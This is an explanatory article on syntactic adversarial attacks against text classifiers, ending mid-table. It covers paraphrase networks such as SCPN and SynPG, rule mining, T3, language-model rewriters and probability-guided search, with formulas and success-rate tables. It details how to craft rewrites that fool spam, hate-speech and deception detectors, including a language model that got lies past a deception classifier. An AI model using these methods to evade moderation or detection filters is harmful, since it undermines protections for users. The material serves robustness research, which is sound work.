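# Syntactic adversarial attacks on language models and the limits of word-level defences

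## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and two ways to reword a sentence

A syntactic adversarial attack changes the grammatical structure of a sentence, but not its meaning, until a language model gets it wrong. Research on adversarial attacks began with image classifiers and later spread to text. Most research on text has studied word-substitution attacks, which replace individual words, usually with synonyms, and leave the sentence structure unchanged. Most defences are also designed against word substitution. These word-level defences may do little to protect a classifier when the same words appear in a new order, so anyone judging whether a classifier withstands rewording needs to know which kinds of rewording its defences cover.

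A text classifier is a function f that takes a piece of text x and returns one label, f(x), from a fixed list. In sentiment analysis, x might be a film review and the labels "positive" and "negative". A spam filter separates spam from legitimate mail. In entailment, also known as natural language inference, the classifier decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. For example, the premise "The cast works hard" contradicts the hypothesis "The cast is idle". Experimenters must choose which of the two sentences the attacker may change. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets the attacker change only the hypothesis, while *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) changes only the premise.

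The classifiers in these two studies learned their task from labelled examples, but a general-purpose language model can do the same job without that training. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) describe how the user supplies an instruction along with the text, the model answers in ordinary words, and the answer is mapped to a label. They used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B this way to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. The situation is much the same for an attacker, since text still goes in and a label still comes out.

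### When a changed text counts as an adversarial example

Write y(x) for the correct label of x, the one a competent human reader would give, and suppose that the classifier gets x right, so that f(x) = y(x). An attacker now turns x into a new text x′. This x′ is an adversarial example if

y(x′) = y(x) and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

A successful attack changes the classifier's label while the correct label stays the same. If the correct label could change too, attacks would be trivial. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, imagine a model that identifies gender. An attacker who changes "she" to "he" will change the model's answer, but the attack is invalid because the new answer is right.

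In research on images, an adversarial change can be defined simply as one nobody can see. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that text has no equivalent, because two different strings of words are never indistinguishable. They define a successful attack by its goal and by constraints on the altered text, which may concern its meaning, its grammar, its overlap with the original in characters, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. In one of their examples, a sentiment classifier correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. The classifier was built on BERT, a language model that researchers commonly adapt to such tasks, and it changed the label to positive when only "film" was replaced with "films".

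Rewording a sentence can preserve its meaning but change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" does this. In sentiment, spam and entailment tasks, a rewording that preserves the meaning normally preserves the label too, and attacks on these tasks rely on that. Researchers still need to check separately whether people give the altered text its original label, a property called validity.

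### From characters to whole sentences

The smallest changes are to characters. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a collection of tests for language models, gives the example of "foolish" spelled "fo01ish". Larger changes replace, delete or insert words. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) applies several such changes to the phrase "a sentiment classification agent". Scattered symbols turn it into "a senti!ment c#lass@ification agent", a synonym into "a sentiment analysis agent", and a deletion into "a classification agent". The deletion loses part of the meaning, which is a common problem with this method.

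Phrase-level attacks change units between the word and the sentence. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2022) uses a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, to find phrases such as noun phrases and verb phrases. It blanks out a phrase that matters to the classifier's answer and has a language model fill the gap, possibly with more or fewer words. Sentence-level attacks rewrite or add whole sentences. Some are syntactic rewrites, which change a sentence's grammatical structure but keep its meaning. Others add distracting text. One method in *Adversarial GLUE* appends "and true is true" five times to the hypothesis of an entailment problem.

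Researchers draw these boundaries differently; Wang and colleagues, for instance, count typos as word-level changes. For defences, the more useful distinction is between attacks that rewrite a sentence's syntax and attacks that leave it roughly intact. In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) group character edits, word swaps and inserted phrases together, because all of them treat a text as a sequence of separate units and keep its rough syntactic structure. They found that this class made up the vast majority of attacks.

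### One sentence, four rewordings

Take a one-sentence review whose correct label is negative: "A clumsy ending ruins the film, although the cast works hard."

| Change | Result | Words | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | A clumsy finale spoils the movie, although the cast works hard. | "Ending", "ruins" and "film" give way to synonyms | Unchanged |
| Active to passive | The film is ruined by a clumsy ending, although the cast works hard. | "Is" and "by" come in; "ruins" becomes "ruined" | The object becomes the subject, and the old subject follows "by" |
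| Moving a clause | Although the cast works hard, a clumsy ending ruins the film. | Unchanged | The "although" clause goes from the end to the front |
| Free paraphrase | The actors do their best, but the film falls apart in its clumsy last scenes. | Only "the", "film" and "clumsy" survive | Two main clauses joined by "but" replace a main and a subordinate clause, in the opposite order |

All four versions are still negative reviews. A word-substitution attack produces the first. The passive and the moved clause change almost only the syntax, while the free paraphrase changes the syntax and most of the words.

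A limit on the share of modified words restrains a word-substitution attack but is almost meaningless for a syntactic one. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which compares defences against word substitution, calculates this common measure as the share of positions at which the new text has a different word from the old one. The synonym version differs at 3 of 11 positions, or 27%, which is within the paper's 30% ceiling for short news items. The version with the moved clause contains exactly the same words but differs at all 11 positions, so it scores 100%. The passive version has 13 words, so the positions no longer line up and the formula does not apply.

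Researchers can keep the two families apart if they take the trouble. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, rewrote exam questions for language models in two separate ways. A question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow begins by saying that he proposed the idea that some motives are "more imperative to survival than others". The synonym version has "motivations" that are "more crucial to existence". The syntactic version keeps the original vocabulary and puts Maslow at the end, after "was proposed by". Besides the passive, their list of permitted transformations includes:

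- extraposition ("That the film fails is clear" becomes "It is clear that the film fails");
- moving a question word ("Which film did she review?" becomes "She reviewed which film?");
- the dative alternation ("She gave the critic a ticket" becomes "She gave a ticket to the critic").

Each applies only under certain conditions. For example, the procedure attempts a passive only when the verb has a direct object and is not "have", and the subject is not "it".

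Most attacks called "syntactic" change words as well as structure. Iyyer and colleagues built a neural network that paraphrases a sentence into a grammatical form the user chooses. It turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", which moves a clause and changes one article. But it also turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief", which moves a clause, replaces "excellent" with "great" and "burglar" with "thief", and drops "seem to be".

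Some of this mixing comes from language itself. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) sorts paraphrases into 25 basic types, grouped as changes of word form, vocabulary, syntax, discourse and so on. It classes each type by the change that triggers it, but notes that this change can force others elsewhere in the sentence. Making an English sentence passive, for example, requires an extra verb. Conversely, replacing "bought" with "sold" in "She bought the house from him" requires reorganising the sentence into "He sold the house to her".

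So the two families overlap, which limits what an experimenter can conclude from a successful attack. If a classifier had failed on the sentence about the thief, the cause might have been the new clause order or the word "thief" alone. To find out, the experimenter would have to test the new words in the old order and the old words in the new order.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker must search many candidate texts to find x′, and the difficulty depends on what the attacker can learn about the classifier. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four settings. In the blind setting, the attacker alters texts without any feedback; the paper puts the paraphrases of Iyyer and colleagues here. In the decision-based setting, the attacker submits texts and sees the predicted label. In the score-based setting, the classifier also returns a probability for each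 class. In the gradient-based setting, the attacker has the full model and can calculate how its output responds to each part of the input.

Probabilities help an attacker a great deal because they show partial progress. If one substitution lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.70, the attacker keeps it and looks for a second. An attacker who sees only labels gets "negative" both times and learns nothing until the label changes. Even with probabilities, the search can take many queries. Zang and colleagues cite an attack that needed more than 2,000 on average for one adversarial example. Both settings exist in practice. In their own tests, Zang and colleagues attacked two commercial sentiment services, Microsoft's through its scores and MeaningCloud's through its labels alone. Sultana and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only labels and may not even know which model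 is behind the filter.

Someone testing their own classifier can give the simulated attacker any of these kinds of access. It makes sense to give more rather than less, because an attacker can ignore extra information, and a classifier that withstands label-only attacks may still fail if its probabilities leak.

### Counting the broken answers

Suppose a tester attacks a classifier on 100 texts. Before the attack it labels 90 of them correctly. The attack skips the other 10, where there is nothing left to break, and finds adversarial examples for 36 of the 90. Two numbers describe the outcome:

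- attack success rate = 36 / 90 = 40%, the share of initially correct answers that the attack turned into errors;
- accuracy under attack = (90 − 36) / 100 = 54%, the share of all the texts that the classifier still gets right.

*SemRoDe* (2024), a paper on a defence against word-level attacks, gives the same two formulas in terms of successful, failed and skipped attacks. Accuracy under attack equals the original accuracy times one minus the success rate, so here it is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54.

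That link is useful for checking published figures, because definitions vary. Li and colleagues describe the success rate as successes divided by "all texts attempted", which could mean either denominator. They report that an attack cut an undefended BERT classifier's accuracy from 94.5% to 19.1%, with a success rate of 79.6%. Dividing by the initially correct texts gives 79.8% and dividing by all texts gives 75.4%, so they must have left out the texts that were wrong from the start. *TextDecepter* (2020) defines the success rate as the drop in accuracy, which would be 36% in the example above. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines "adversarial accuracy" as 100 minus the success rate, which would be 60%. The same experiment could therefore be reported with a success rate of 36% or 40% and an accuracy of 54% or 60%.

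*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) explains that counting only initially correct texts keeps the classifier's ordinary mistakes from distorting the measure of its robustness. However, the success rate then hides those mistakes. A poor classifier that starts with 60 correct answers out of 100 and loses 24 of them also has a success rate of 40%, but its accuracy under attack is only 36%. A comparison of defences therefore needs both the success rate and the accuracy under attack.

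A figure for accuracy under attack also needs to come with the terms of the attack, including how many queries it was allowed. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* sets no limit on queries, because a tight limit makes any classifier look more robust. Li and colleagues allow 50 queries per word of the text, or 2,200 for a 44-word news item. The 54% in the example is therefore the accuracy left after one particular attack, and a better search or a different kind of rewording could lower it further.

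Word substitution became the usual test case for defences largely because it is easy to define. A list of permitted synonyms for each word exactly defines the set of altered texts, although that set has a median of 10³¹ members for the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used. Substitution also isolates the effect of vocabulary, and *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) still uses it as one of the simplest and most controllable ways to edit a text. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, add that spell checkers can often deal with typos and that paraphrasing attacks typically fail to preserve meaning, which leaves synonym substitution as the main concern.

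The worry about synonyms is justified. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) reached success rates above 99% by replacing and deleting words. Bouri and Saoud's case for dismissing paraphrase is weaker, because the paraphrasing attacks they cite date from 2020 and 2022, and language models have since become far better at rewriting sentences.

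## Producing syntactic rewrites

A word-substitution attack needs only a list of synonyms, but a syntactic attack has to move the parts of a sentence and adjust verbs and function words to fit, without losing any of the meaning. Before 2018, researchers relied on hand-written grammars, which covered only a few structures. Iyyer and colleagues then trained a more general paraphrasing network, the syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN). Researchers have since used it to attack classifiers, to make training data for more robust ones, and as a baseline for other rewriting methods.

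### From a sentence to a template and back

Training such a network takes many pairs of sentences that have the same meaning but different structures. Iyyer and colleagues took theirs from ParaNMT-50M, a collection that two of them had built by back-translation. They started with Czech sentences that already had English translations and used a translation program to translate the Czech into English again. Matching the two English versions of each sentence gave more than 50 million pairs.

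To find out how the two sentences in a pair differed in structure, the researchers ran a parser over both. A parser produces a tree, and nested brackets put that tree on a single line. For "She drove home." the line is

`(S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.))`

S is the whole sentence. It contains a noun phrase (NP) consisting of a pronoun (PRP), followed by a verb phrase (VP) and the full stop. The verb phrase contains a past-tense verb (VBD) and a second noun phrase, which is just the noun "home" (NN). The line shows only the sentence's structure, without its words.

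During training, SCPN received one sentence of a pair together with the tree of the other, and learned to produce the other sentence. The researchers also trained it on every pair in reverse, to offset the habits of the translation program. The network writes its output word by word. At step t it computes

h_t = LSTM([w_{t−1}; a_t; z_t]),

where an LSTM is a kind of network that processes a sequence one item at a time and h_t is its internal state, which determines the next word. The inputs are the previous word (w_{t−1}), a weighted average over the source sentence (a_t) and a weighted average over the target tree (z_t). The weights change at every step, so each new word depends most on the relevant part of the tree.

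A full tree is hard to specify for a sentence that does not exist yet. Iyyer and colleagues therefore let the user supply only a parse template, which consists of the root of the tree and the level just below it. The template of "She drove home." is `(S(NP)(VP)(.))`. To move the "although" clause to the front of "A clumsy ending ruins the film, although the cast works hard", a user would ask for `(S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.))`, where SBAR marks a subordinate clause. But when the researchers fed templates straight into SCPN, the output often lost the meaning of the source and shrank to short, formulaic sentences. The network apparently depended on the full tree for the length of its output and the order of the clauses. They added a second network, the parse generator, to fill in the missing levels. Producing a rewrite then takes five steps:

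1. Parse the source sentence.
2. Choose a template.
3. Have the parse generator turn the source tree and the template into a full target tree.
4. Have SCPN write a sentence from the source sentence and the target tree.
5. Discard the result unless it passes two filters: an n-gram overlap of at least 0.5 with the source (n-grams are runs of consecutive words), and a similarity of at least 0.7 between vectors that represent the meanings of the two sentences.

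The parse generator produced trees with the requested template 99.9% of the time, but only 51.6% of the finished sentences had that template. The figure was 64.5% when SCPN received the true tree of a known paraphrase. This measure is strict, since one extra phrase near the top of the tree counts as a miss. Controlling the structure lowered quality only slightly. Crowd workers rated 62.3% of the filtered rewrites as grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% as ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% as not paraphrases. For ordinary back-translation, the shares were 65.0%, 17.3% and 17.7%.

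Many of the failures stem from the choice of template. Given a template for a fragment that opens with an interjection, SCPN turned the test sentence "with the help of captain picard, the borg will be prepared for everything" into "oh, come on captain picard, the borg line for everything." A template can also have too few clauses for the sentence. Given one with two clauses, SCPN kept "give me some water, my lips are dry" and dropped a third clause, in which the speaker promises to try to talk.

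Iyyer and colleagues used the twenty most frequent templates in their data. *A Quality-based Syntactic Template Retriever for Syntactically-controlled Paraphrase Generation* (2023) lists several alternatives, such as finding a training sentence with a similar structure and using the parse tree of its paraphrase. *ParaAMR* (2023) compared paraphrase collections as training data for SCPN-style generators and got the best results from one with several structurally different paraphrases for each source sentence.

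### Moving the structure or swapping the words

Iyyer and colleagues attacked two LSTM-based classifiers. One judged the sentiment of film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which has long and varied sentences, and the other judged entailment on SICK, which has short and simple ones. For each held-out example, they picked ten of their twenty templates at random and generated a rewrite for each. They counted the example as broken if the classifier was right about the original but wrong about at least one rewrite. For comparison, they used the ten most probable back-translations of the same sentence. To measure validity, they asked crowd workers to label 100 adversarial examples from each method on each task.

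| Task | Rewriting method | Examples broken | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST) | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| Sentiment (SST) | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| Entailment (SICK) | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| Entailment (SICK) | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% |

The "broken" figures are shares of all held-out examples, so the attack success rates are higher. If the classifiers were as accurate on these examples as on the test set (83.1% for sentiment and 82.1% for entailment), SCPN's success rates were about 50% and 41%.

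The comparison with back-translation separates the effect of structure from the effect of rewording in general. Both methods had ten attempts per sentence, and SCPN was trained on output from the same translation program used for back-translation. Without any control over structure, that program mostly replaces words. In one review of an actor's performance, it changed "frailty" to "weakness" and "ruthlessness" to "recklessness" but kept the order of the sentence. SCPN mostly keeps the vocabulary and rearranges the sentence. It broke twice as many examples as back-translation in sentiment and two-thirds more in entailment, which suggests that structure matters as well as word choice.

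Structure may not explain the whole gap. SCPN's rewrites were also more varied, because ten templates force ten different sentences, while the ten most likely back-translations of a sentence tend to resemble one another. Iyyer and colleagues tried to make the back-translations more varied, but crowd workers then rated 49% of them as not paraphrases. SCPN's rewrites also lose content. One positive review began "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style", and the rewrite that fooled the classifier omitted "moody" and "heartbreaking", which could have caused the error as easily as the new structure.

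Multiplying the two columns of the table roughly corrects for invalid rewrites. By this estimate, valid SCPN rewrites break about 32% of sentiment examples and 26% of entailment examples, compared with 14% and 17% for back-translation. SCPN still leads, though nearly a quarter of its apparent successes come from invalid rewrites.

### Learning without paired sentences

SCPN depends on its 50 million pairs, and for many languages and specialist fields no such collection exists. Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, removed the need for them with a system called SynPG. It learns from ordinary sentences and a parser. In training, each sentence x is split into an unordered collection of its words, x̄, and its tree, p_x, and the network has to put the sentence back together. It does so by minimising

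L = −Σ log P(y_i = x_i | x̄, p_x, y_1, …, y_{i−1}),

which penalises it for giving a low probability to the correct next word. To make a paraphrase, a user keeps the words and supplies a different tree. Removing the word order is essential. When Huang and Chang gave a similar network the intact sentence along with its tree, it learned to copy the sentence and ignore the tree.

A network trained this way tends to reuse the source's words. To reduce this, Huang and Chang deleted each word with a probability of 0.4 during training, so that SynPG had to generate words missing from its input. A higher deletion rate made the output follow the requested structure more closely but preserve less of the meaning.

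When given the full tree of a known paraphrase, SynPG matched the paraphrase's template 71.0% of the time on sentences from ParaNMT-50M, and SCPN did so 83.9% of the time. Iyyer and colleagues had measured 64.5% for SCPN on other sentences from the same collection, so these rates depend heavily on the test. SynPG's rate fell to 54.1% when it was given only a template. On questions from Quora, its rate was 82.6% at first and 86.3% after further training that included Quora sentences, close to SCPN's 87.1%.

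Crowd workers judged 44.3% of SynPG's filtered rewrites to be grammatical paraphrases, compared with 63.6% for back-translation. They judged another 32.0% of SynPG's rewrites to be paraphrases with grammatical errors. But SynPG was far more likely to produce a grammatical paraphrase with the requested structure, doing so in 28.9% of its rewrites, compared with 11.0% for back-translation.

SynPG's input also doesn't always determine which noun is the subject and which is the object. "The critic mocked the director" and "The director mocked the critic" contain the same words and have the same tree, so SynPG receives identical input for both. Huang and Chang acknowledge that swapping subject and object changes the meaning, and rely on the network to infer a plausible order from the sentences it has seen. That works for "eats" and "apples", but it cannot work when either order makes sense. The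 choice of template can change the meaning too. In one of their examples, "can you adjust the cameras?" becomes "you can adjust the cameras." A sentiment label might still be correct after a question becomes a statement, but an entailment label might not.

### Rules that people can inspect

A rule avoids some of these surprises because a person can read it before anyone applies it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, found a way to mine such rules from a classifier's own mistakes. They generated paraphrases by translating sentences into Portuguese and French and back, and kept those that changed the classifier's answer. They scored each paraphrase x′ of a sentence x as

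S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)),

which compares the probability that back-translation yields x′ with the probability that it returns x unchanged. From "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?", for example, their program proposed several search-and-replace rules of varying generality, such as "What" → "Which" and "What" plus any noun → "Which" plus that noun. It discarded rules expected to preserve meaning in fewer than 90% of cases. "What" → "Which" fell at this stage because it also produces "Which is he doing?" From the rest it picked a small set that caused many errors with little overlap, and people then accepted or rejected each rule.

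Experts exposed more errors by choosing among mined rules than by writing their own. Twenty-six people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing first wrote rules, then judged twenty mined ones. For a sentiment classifier, the rules they wrote turned 3.3% of correct answers into errors, and the mined rules they accepted turned 10.9%. Judging took 5.4 minutes on average, compared with 12.9 for writing. For a system that answers questions about pictures, however, they accepted fewer than nine of the twenty mined rules. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which turned "What is on?" into "What is in?"

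The more basic weakness of these rules, as a test of sentence structure, is that few of them change it. Typical rules for sentiment replace "movie" with "film" or "is" with "was". Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to the translation programs, which tend to keep the structure of a sentence. When they asked crowd workers to fool the same classifier, the workers changed an average of 43 characters per sentence, compared with 9 for the automatic paraphrases, and often restructured the sentence. One worker turned "Also great directing and photography" into "Photography and directing were on point."

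Experts can write rules that change sentence structure. To build *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang and colleagues used one such set, designed to preserve entailment, along with two other methods, SCPN and T3.

### A tree that stays the same

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019), in *T3*, encode a sentence as numbers along its dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The encoder works from the individual words up to the root. The attacker then looks for a small change z* to the encoding z by minimising

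‖z*‖ + c · f(z + z*),

where f is large while the classifier still resists the answer the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between success and a small change. A decoder turns the altered numbers back into words. Altering the numbers for individual words gives a word-level attack, and altering those at the root changes the sentence as a whole.

T3's decoder follows the same tree as its encoder, which keeps the sentence structure and changes only the words, so the output is not a syntactic rewrite in the usual sense. In the paper's main example, "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989" becomes "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988". The attacker adds this false sentence to a passage about a television series, leaving the original text unchanged, and a question-answering system then answers that Trump ended the series. T3 therefore tests whether an added sentence changes a model's output.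 A classifier could pass that test and still fail on a sentence rewritten in the passive.

The attack also needs the classifier's gradients. With them, the word-level version made a BERT sentiment classifier give the attacker's chosen rating 99.0% of the time. The rate was 49.9% when the texts had been prepared against a different classifier. The root-level version was less effective in the paper's tests, but people preferred its language by about two to one.

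*Adversarial GLUE* classifies T3's root-level version as a syntactic attack and reports results for all three methods on the same scale. The table shows attack success rates for one sentiment task (SST-2) and two entailment tasks (MNLI and RTE), averaged over three classifiers built on BERT and its successor RoBERTa. The figure after each arrow is the rate that remained after Wang and colleagues screened the examples.

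| Task | Hand-written rules | SCPN | T3, root level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.57% → 0.23% | 65.37% → 6.88% | 97.69% → 10.45% |
| MNLI | 2.25% → 0.30% | 87.73% → 6.75% | 91.23% → 3.41% |
| RTE | 6.62% → 2.53% | 88.45% → 8.30% | 92.39% → 7.05% |

The rules rarely fooled a classifier. Each rule applies only where its pattern occurs and produces one fixed rewrite, while SCPN produces ten. SCPN's raw rates show that replacing LSTMs with BERT had not removed the weakness Iyyer and colleagues found.

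Automatic checks removed 60–80% of examples across all the attacks in the benchmark, so the steep fall after screening is less damaging to SCPN and T3 than it looks. To pass, an example had to fool the other classifiers as well as the one it was made for. These checks did not test whether the meaning survived. Of the examples that reached human annotators, 30–40% failed because the annotators disagreed, and another 20–30% because they agreed on a different label. A raw success rate for any of these methods therefore overstates how many good adversarial examples it finds.

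### Language models as rewriters

A general-purpose language model can rewrite a sentence on request, with no paired data, template or access to the classifier. At first, however, it could not keep to a particular structure. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (2023) gave ChatGPT five worked examples and asked it to paraphrase sentences using the structure of a model sentence. The study counted the edits needed to turn the top levels of the paraphrase's syntax tree into those of the model sentence's tree. ChatGPT's paraphrases averaged 1.2 edits, compared with 1.5 when it received no instruction about structure. Those of AESOP, a specialised paraphraser with only 140 million parameters, averaged 0.5. Describing the target tree in words helped ChatGPT even less than showing it a model sentence.

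Control has since improved. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) change how a language model picks its words without changing the model itself. Their method samples candidate continuations while a separate syntactic tagger checks each new piece of text against the target tree. With the open model Llama3-8B, the F1 score for the match between output and target rose from 35 to about 93 out of 100, with no loss of fluency. The tester has to run the model and intervene at every step, which an ordinary chat service does not allow.

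A simpler way to keep control is to name one grammatical change and forbid all others. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) prompts a model only to switch a statement between active and passive. The model must keep every name, number, tense and quantifier, preserve what each negation applies to, and keep the agent in a "by" phrase. If the change is impossible, it must answer "not applicable". These details matter because a passive can change the meaning of some sentences. "Every critic praised one film" allows each critic a different film, while "One film was praised by every critic" suggests they all praised the same one.

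Kostić and colleagues leave less of the decision to the model. Before rewriting the exam questions with which they tested 23 language models, they ran a parser over each sentence to find its subject, objects and clauses. The program then chose at random among those of its eight transformations whose conditions the sentence met. Llama-3.3-70B then received the sentence, the name of the transformation and the parts to move, with an instruction to leave embedded clauses alone. This method separates structure from vocabulary more cleanly than any other here, and it doesn't require training a network. Its range is narrow, though, because sentences that meet none of the conditions stay unchanged and none of the eight transformations moves an "although" clause. The parser also runs before the rewrite, so a tester who wants to be sure that the model made the requested change has to parse the result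 as well.

Free rewriting has the opposite strengths. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 and human volunteers rewrite statements to mislead a classifier that separates truthful statements from deceptive ones. Both had up to ten attempts at each statement and saw the classifier's confidence after each attempt. They were asked to keep the meaning and stay within 20 words of the original length, but could change the structure and vocabulary.

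Llama made lies pass as truths 90.6% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the volunteers. It also kept closer to the original content. Independent raters judged whether each text followed from a short summary of the original story, and they rated Llama's versions as highly as the originals. They rated the volunteers' versions lower, and the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated of these. Llama was less reliable about length. The researchers discarded 52 of its 330 attempts (15.8%) because at least one version was too short.

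The results reversed when the task was to make truthful statements look deceptive. The volunteers succeeded 52.2% of the time and Llama only 4.2%. Pfründer and colleagues analysed the texts and concluded that the volunteers used specific cues to deception, whereas Llama made much the same general changes whatever the task, and those changes happen to make a text look truthful. A language model's own style can therefore bias all its rewrites in one direction. A tester who had used only Llama would have concluded that the classifier almost never mistakes a reworded truth for a lie, although people could make it do so about half the time.

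## Searching for the rewrite that fools the classifier

Llama's success at passing off lies as truths depended heavily on whether it was told to mislead the classifier and whether it could keep trying with feedback. When Pfründer and colleagues asked it for one paraphrase without mentioning deception, the classifier accepted 35.4% of the lies as truthful. When told to mislead the classifier, Llama succeeded with 53.8% on the first attempt and 90.6% after further attempts with feedback. The classifier was the same throughout, so a tester could have published any of the three figures as a measure of its weakness. But searching only works if some rewrite fools the classifier. In the opposite task, making truths look deceptive, Llama never succeeded on its first attempt, and further attempts hardly helped.

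A robustness test can prove that a classifier fails on some rewrite of a text, but not that it withstands them all. The tester tries only a small fraction of the valid rewrites, and a classifier that gets all of those right may still fail on others. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy over all valid rewrites. A better search brings the measurement closer to the true value.

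### Blind, label-based and probability-based search

SCPN and SynPG submit paraphrases to the classifier without using its responses to guide the search. A label-based search stops at the first paraphrase that causes an error. A probability-based search can also rank the paraphrases that don't cause an error. The simplest version takes a list of paraphrases and picks the one for which the classifier assigns the lowest probability to the correct class.

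Blind and label-based search differ little in practice. Iyyer and colleagues generated ten rewrites per example without feedback, but counted the attack as a success if any one of them caused an error. A label-based search through the same ten rewrites would have done just as well.

Class probabilities are most useful when the attacker can use them to choose what to try next. A word-substitution attack can build on each helpful swap, but a list of whole paraphrases gives the attacker no way to choose the next one. Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, solved this problem by searching numerical representations of sentences instead of the sentences themselves.

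### How S2B2-Attack follows the probabilities

Their method, S2B2-Attack, relies on a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns a sentence into a vector, its code, and the decoder turns a code back into a sentence. Nearby codes tend to give similar sentences, so a small change to the code should produce a paraphrase. For an original text x with the correct label y, the attack goes through these steps:

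1. Encode the text as z = f_e(x).
2. Draw 20 random vectors δ_i from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ².
3. Add each to the code and decode the result, which gives 20 candidates x*_i = f_d(z + δ_i).
4. Submit the candidates to the classifier and compute a loss for each from the probabilities it returns.
5. Move μ in the direction that should lower the average loss, and return to step 2, for up to 50 rounds.

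The loss is

L′(x*) = max{0, log F(x*)_y − max_{i≠y} log F(x*)_i} + λ · D(x, x*),

where F(x*)_i is the probability that the classifier gives to class i. The first term measures how far the correct class leads its strongest rival. If the correct class has a probability of 0.70 and the best wrong class 0.20, the term is log(0.70/0.20) = 1.25. At 0.45 and 0.40 it is 0.12. The label is still correct in both cases, but the loss shows that the second rewrite has almost succeeded. Once a wrong class takes the lead, the term stays at zero, and the attack gains nothing by making the classifier more confident in its error.

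The second term penalises rewrites that are less similar to the original. D is one minus BERTScore, which matches each word of the original with the most similar word in the rewrite and gives rare words more weight. The coefficient λ sets how much a loss in similarity counts against progress towards an error.

The attacker cannot differentiate this loss, because the classifier's weights are hidden. Natural evolution strategies, the search method in step 5, estimate the gradient from the samples alone. For Gaussian noise the estimate is

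∇_μ J ≈ (1/20) · Σ L′(x*_i) · (δ_i − μ) / σ²,

where J is the average loss. Each term points from the current mean towards one of the random vectors and is as large as the loss that vector produced. Subtracting a small multiple of the sum pushes μ away from every vector in proportion to its loss, so over many rounds μ drifts towards the vectors that brought the classifier closest to an error.

Moraffah and Liu tested the attack on news items that a classifier sorts into four topics (AG News), film reviews (IMDB) and business reviews (Yelp). The table gives success rates against BERT. It includes two sentence-only versions of MAYA, which can also attack at other levels. One version uses labels and the other uses probabilities. The GAN-based attack generates its candidates with a different kind of network.

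| Attack | Feedback used | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2B2-Attack | Probabilities | 81.2% | 62.2% | 66.9% |
| MAYA | Probabilities | 75.2% | 54.7% | 52.8% |
| MAYA | Labels | 71.3% | 49.8% | 48.9% |
| GAN-based | Labels | 70.2% | 44.6% | 38.6% |
| SynPG | None | 66.8% | 35.1% | 45.1% |
| SCPN | None | 63.4% | 38.2% | 48.2% |

The two attacks that used probabilities came first and second on every dataset. Labels helped less reliably. On Yelp, the GAN-based attack did worse than both blind paraphrasers, so a poor generator can cancel the benefit of feedback.

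### Separating the search from the generator

S2B2-Attack differs from SCPN in both its generator and its search, and either difference could explain its lead. Moraffah and Liu therefore combined each generator with several searches. The last column of the next table is empty for the paraphraser because its candidates have no codes for the search to move along.

| Generator | Dataset | Blind | Label-based | Lowest probability | Estimated gradient |
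|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser | AG News | 63.4% | 68.1% | 75.2% | – |
| Autoencoder | AG News | 69.1% | 75.4% | 77.3% | 81.2% |
| Paraphraser | IMDB | 38.2% | 42.9% | 54.7% | – |
| Autoencoder | IMDB | 40.1% | 45.9% | 52.3% | 62.2% |

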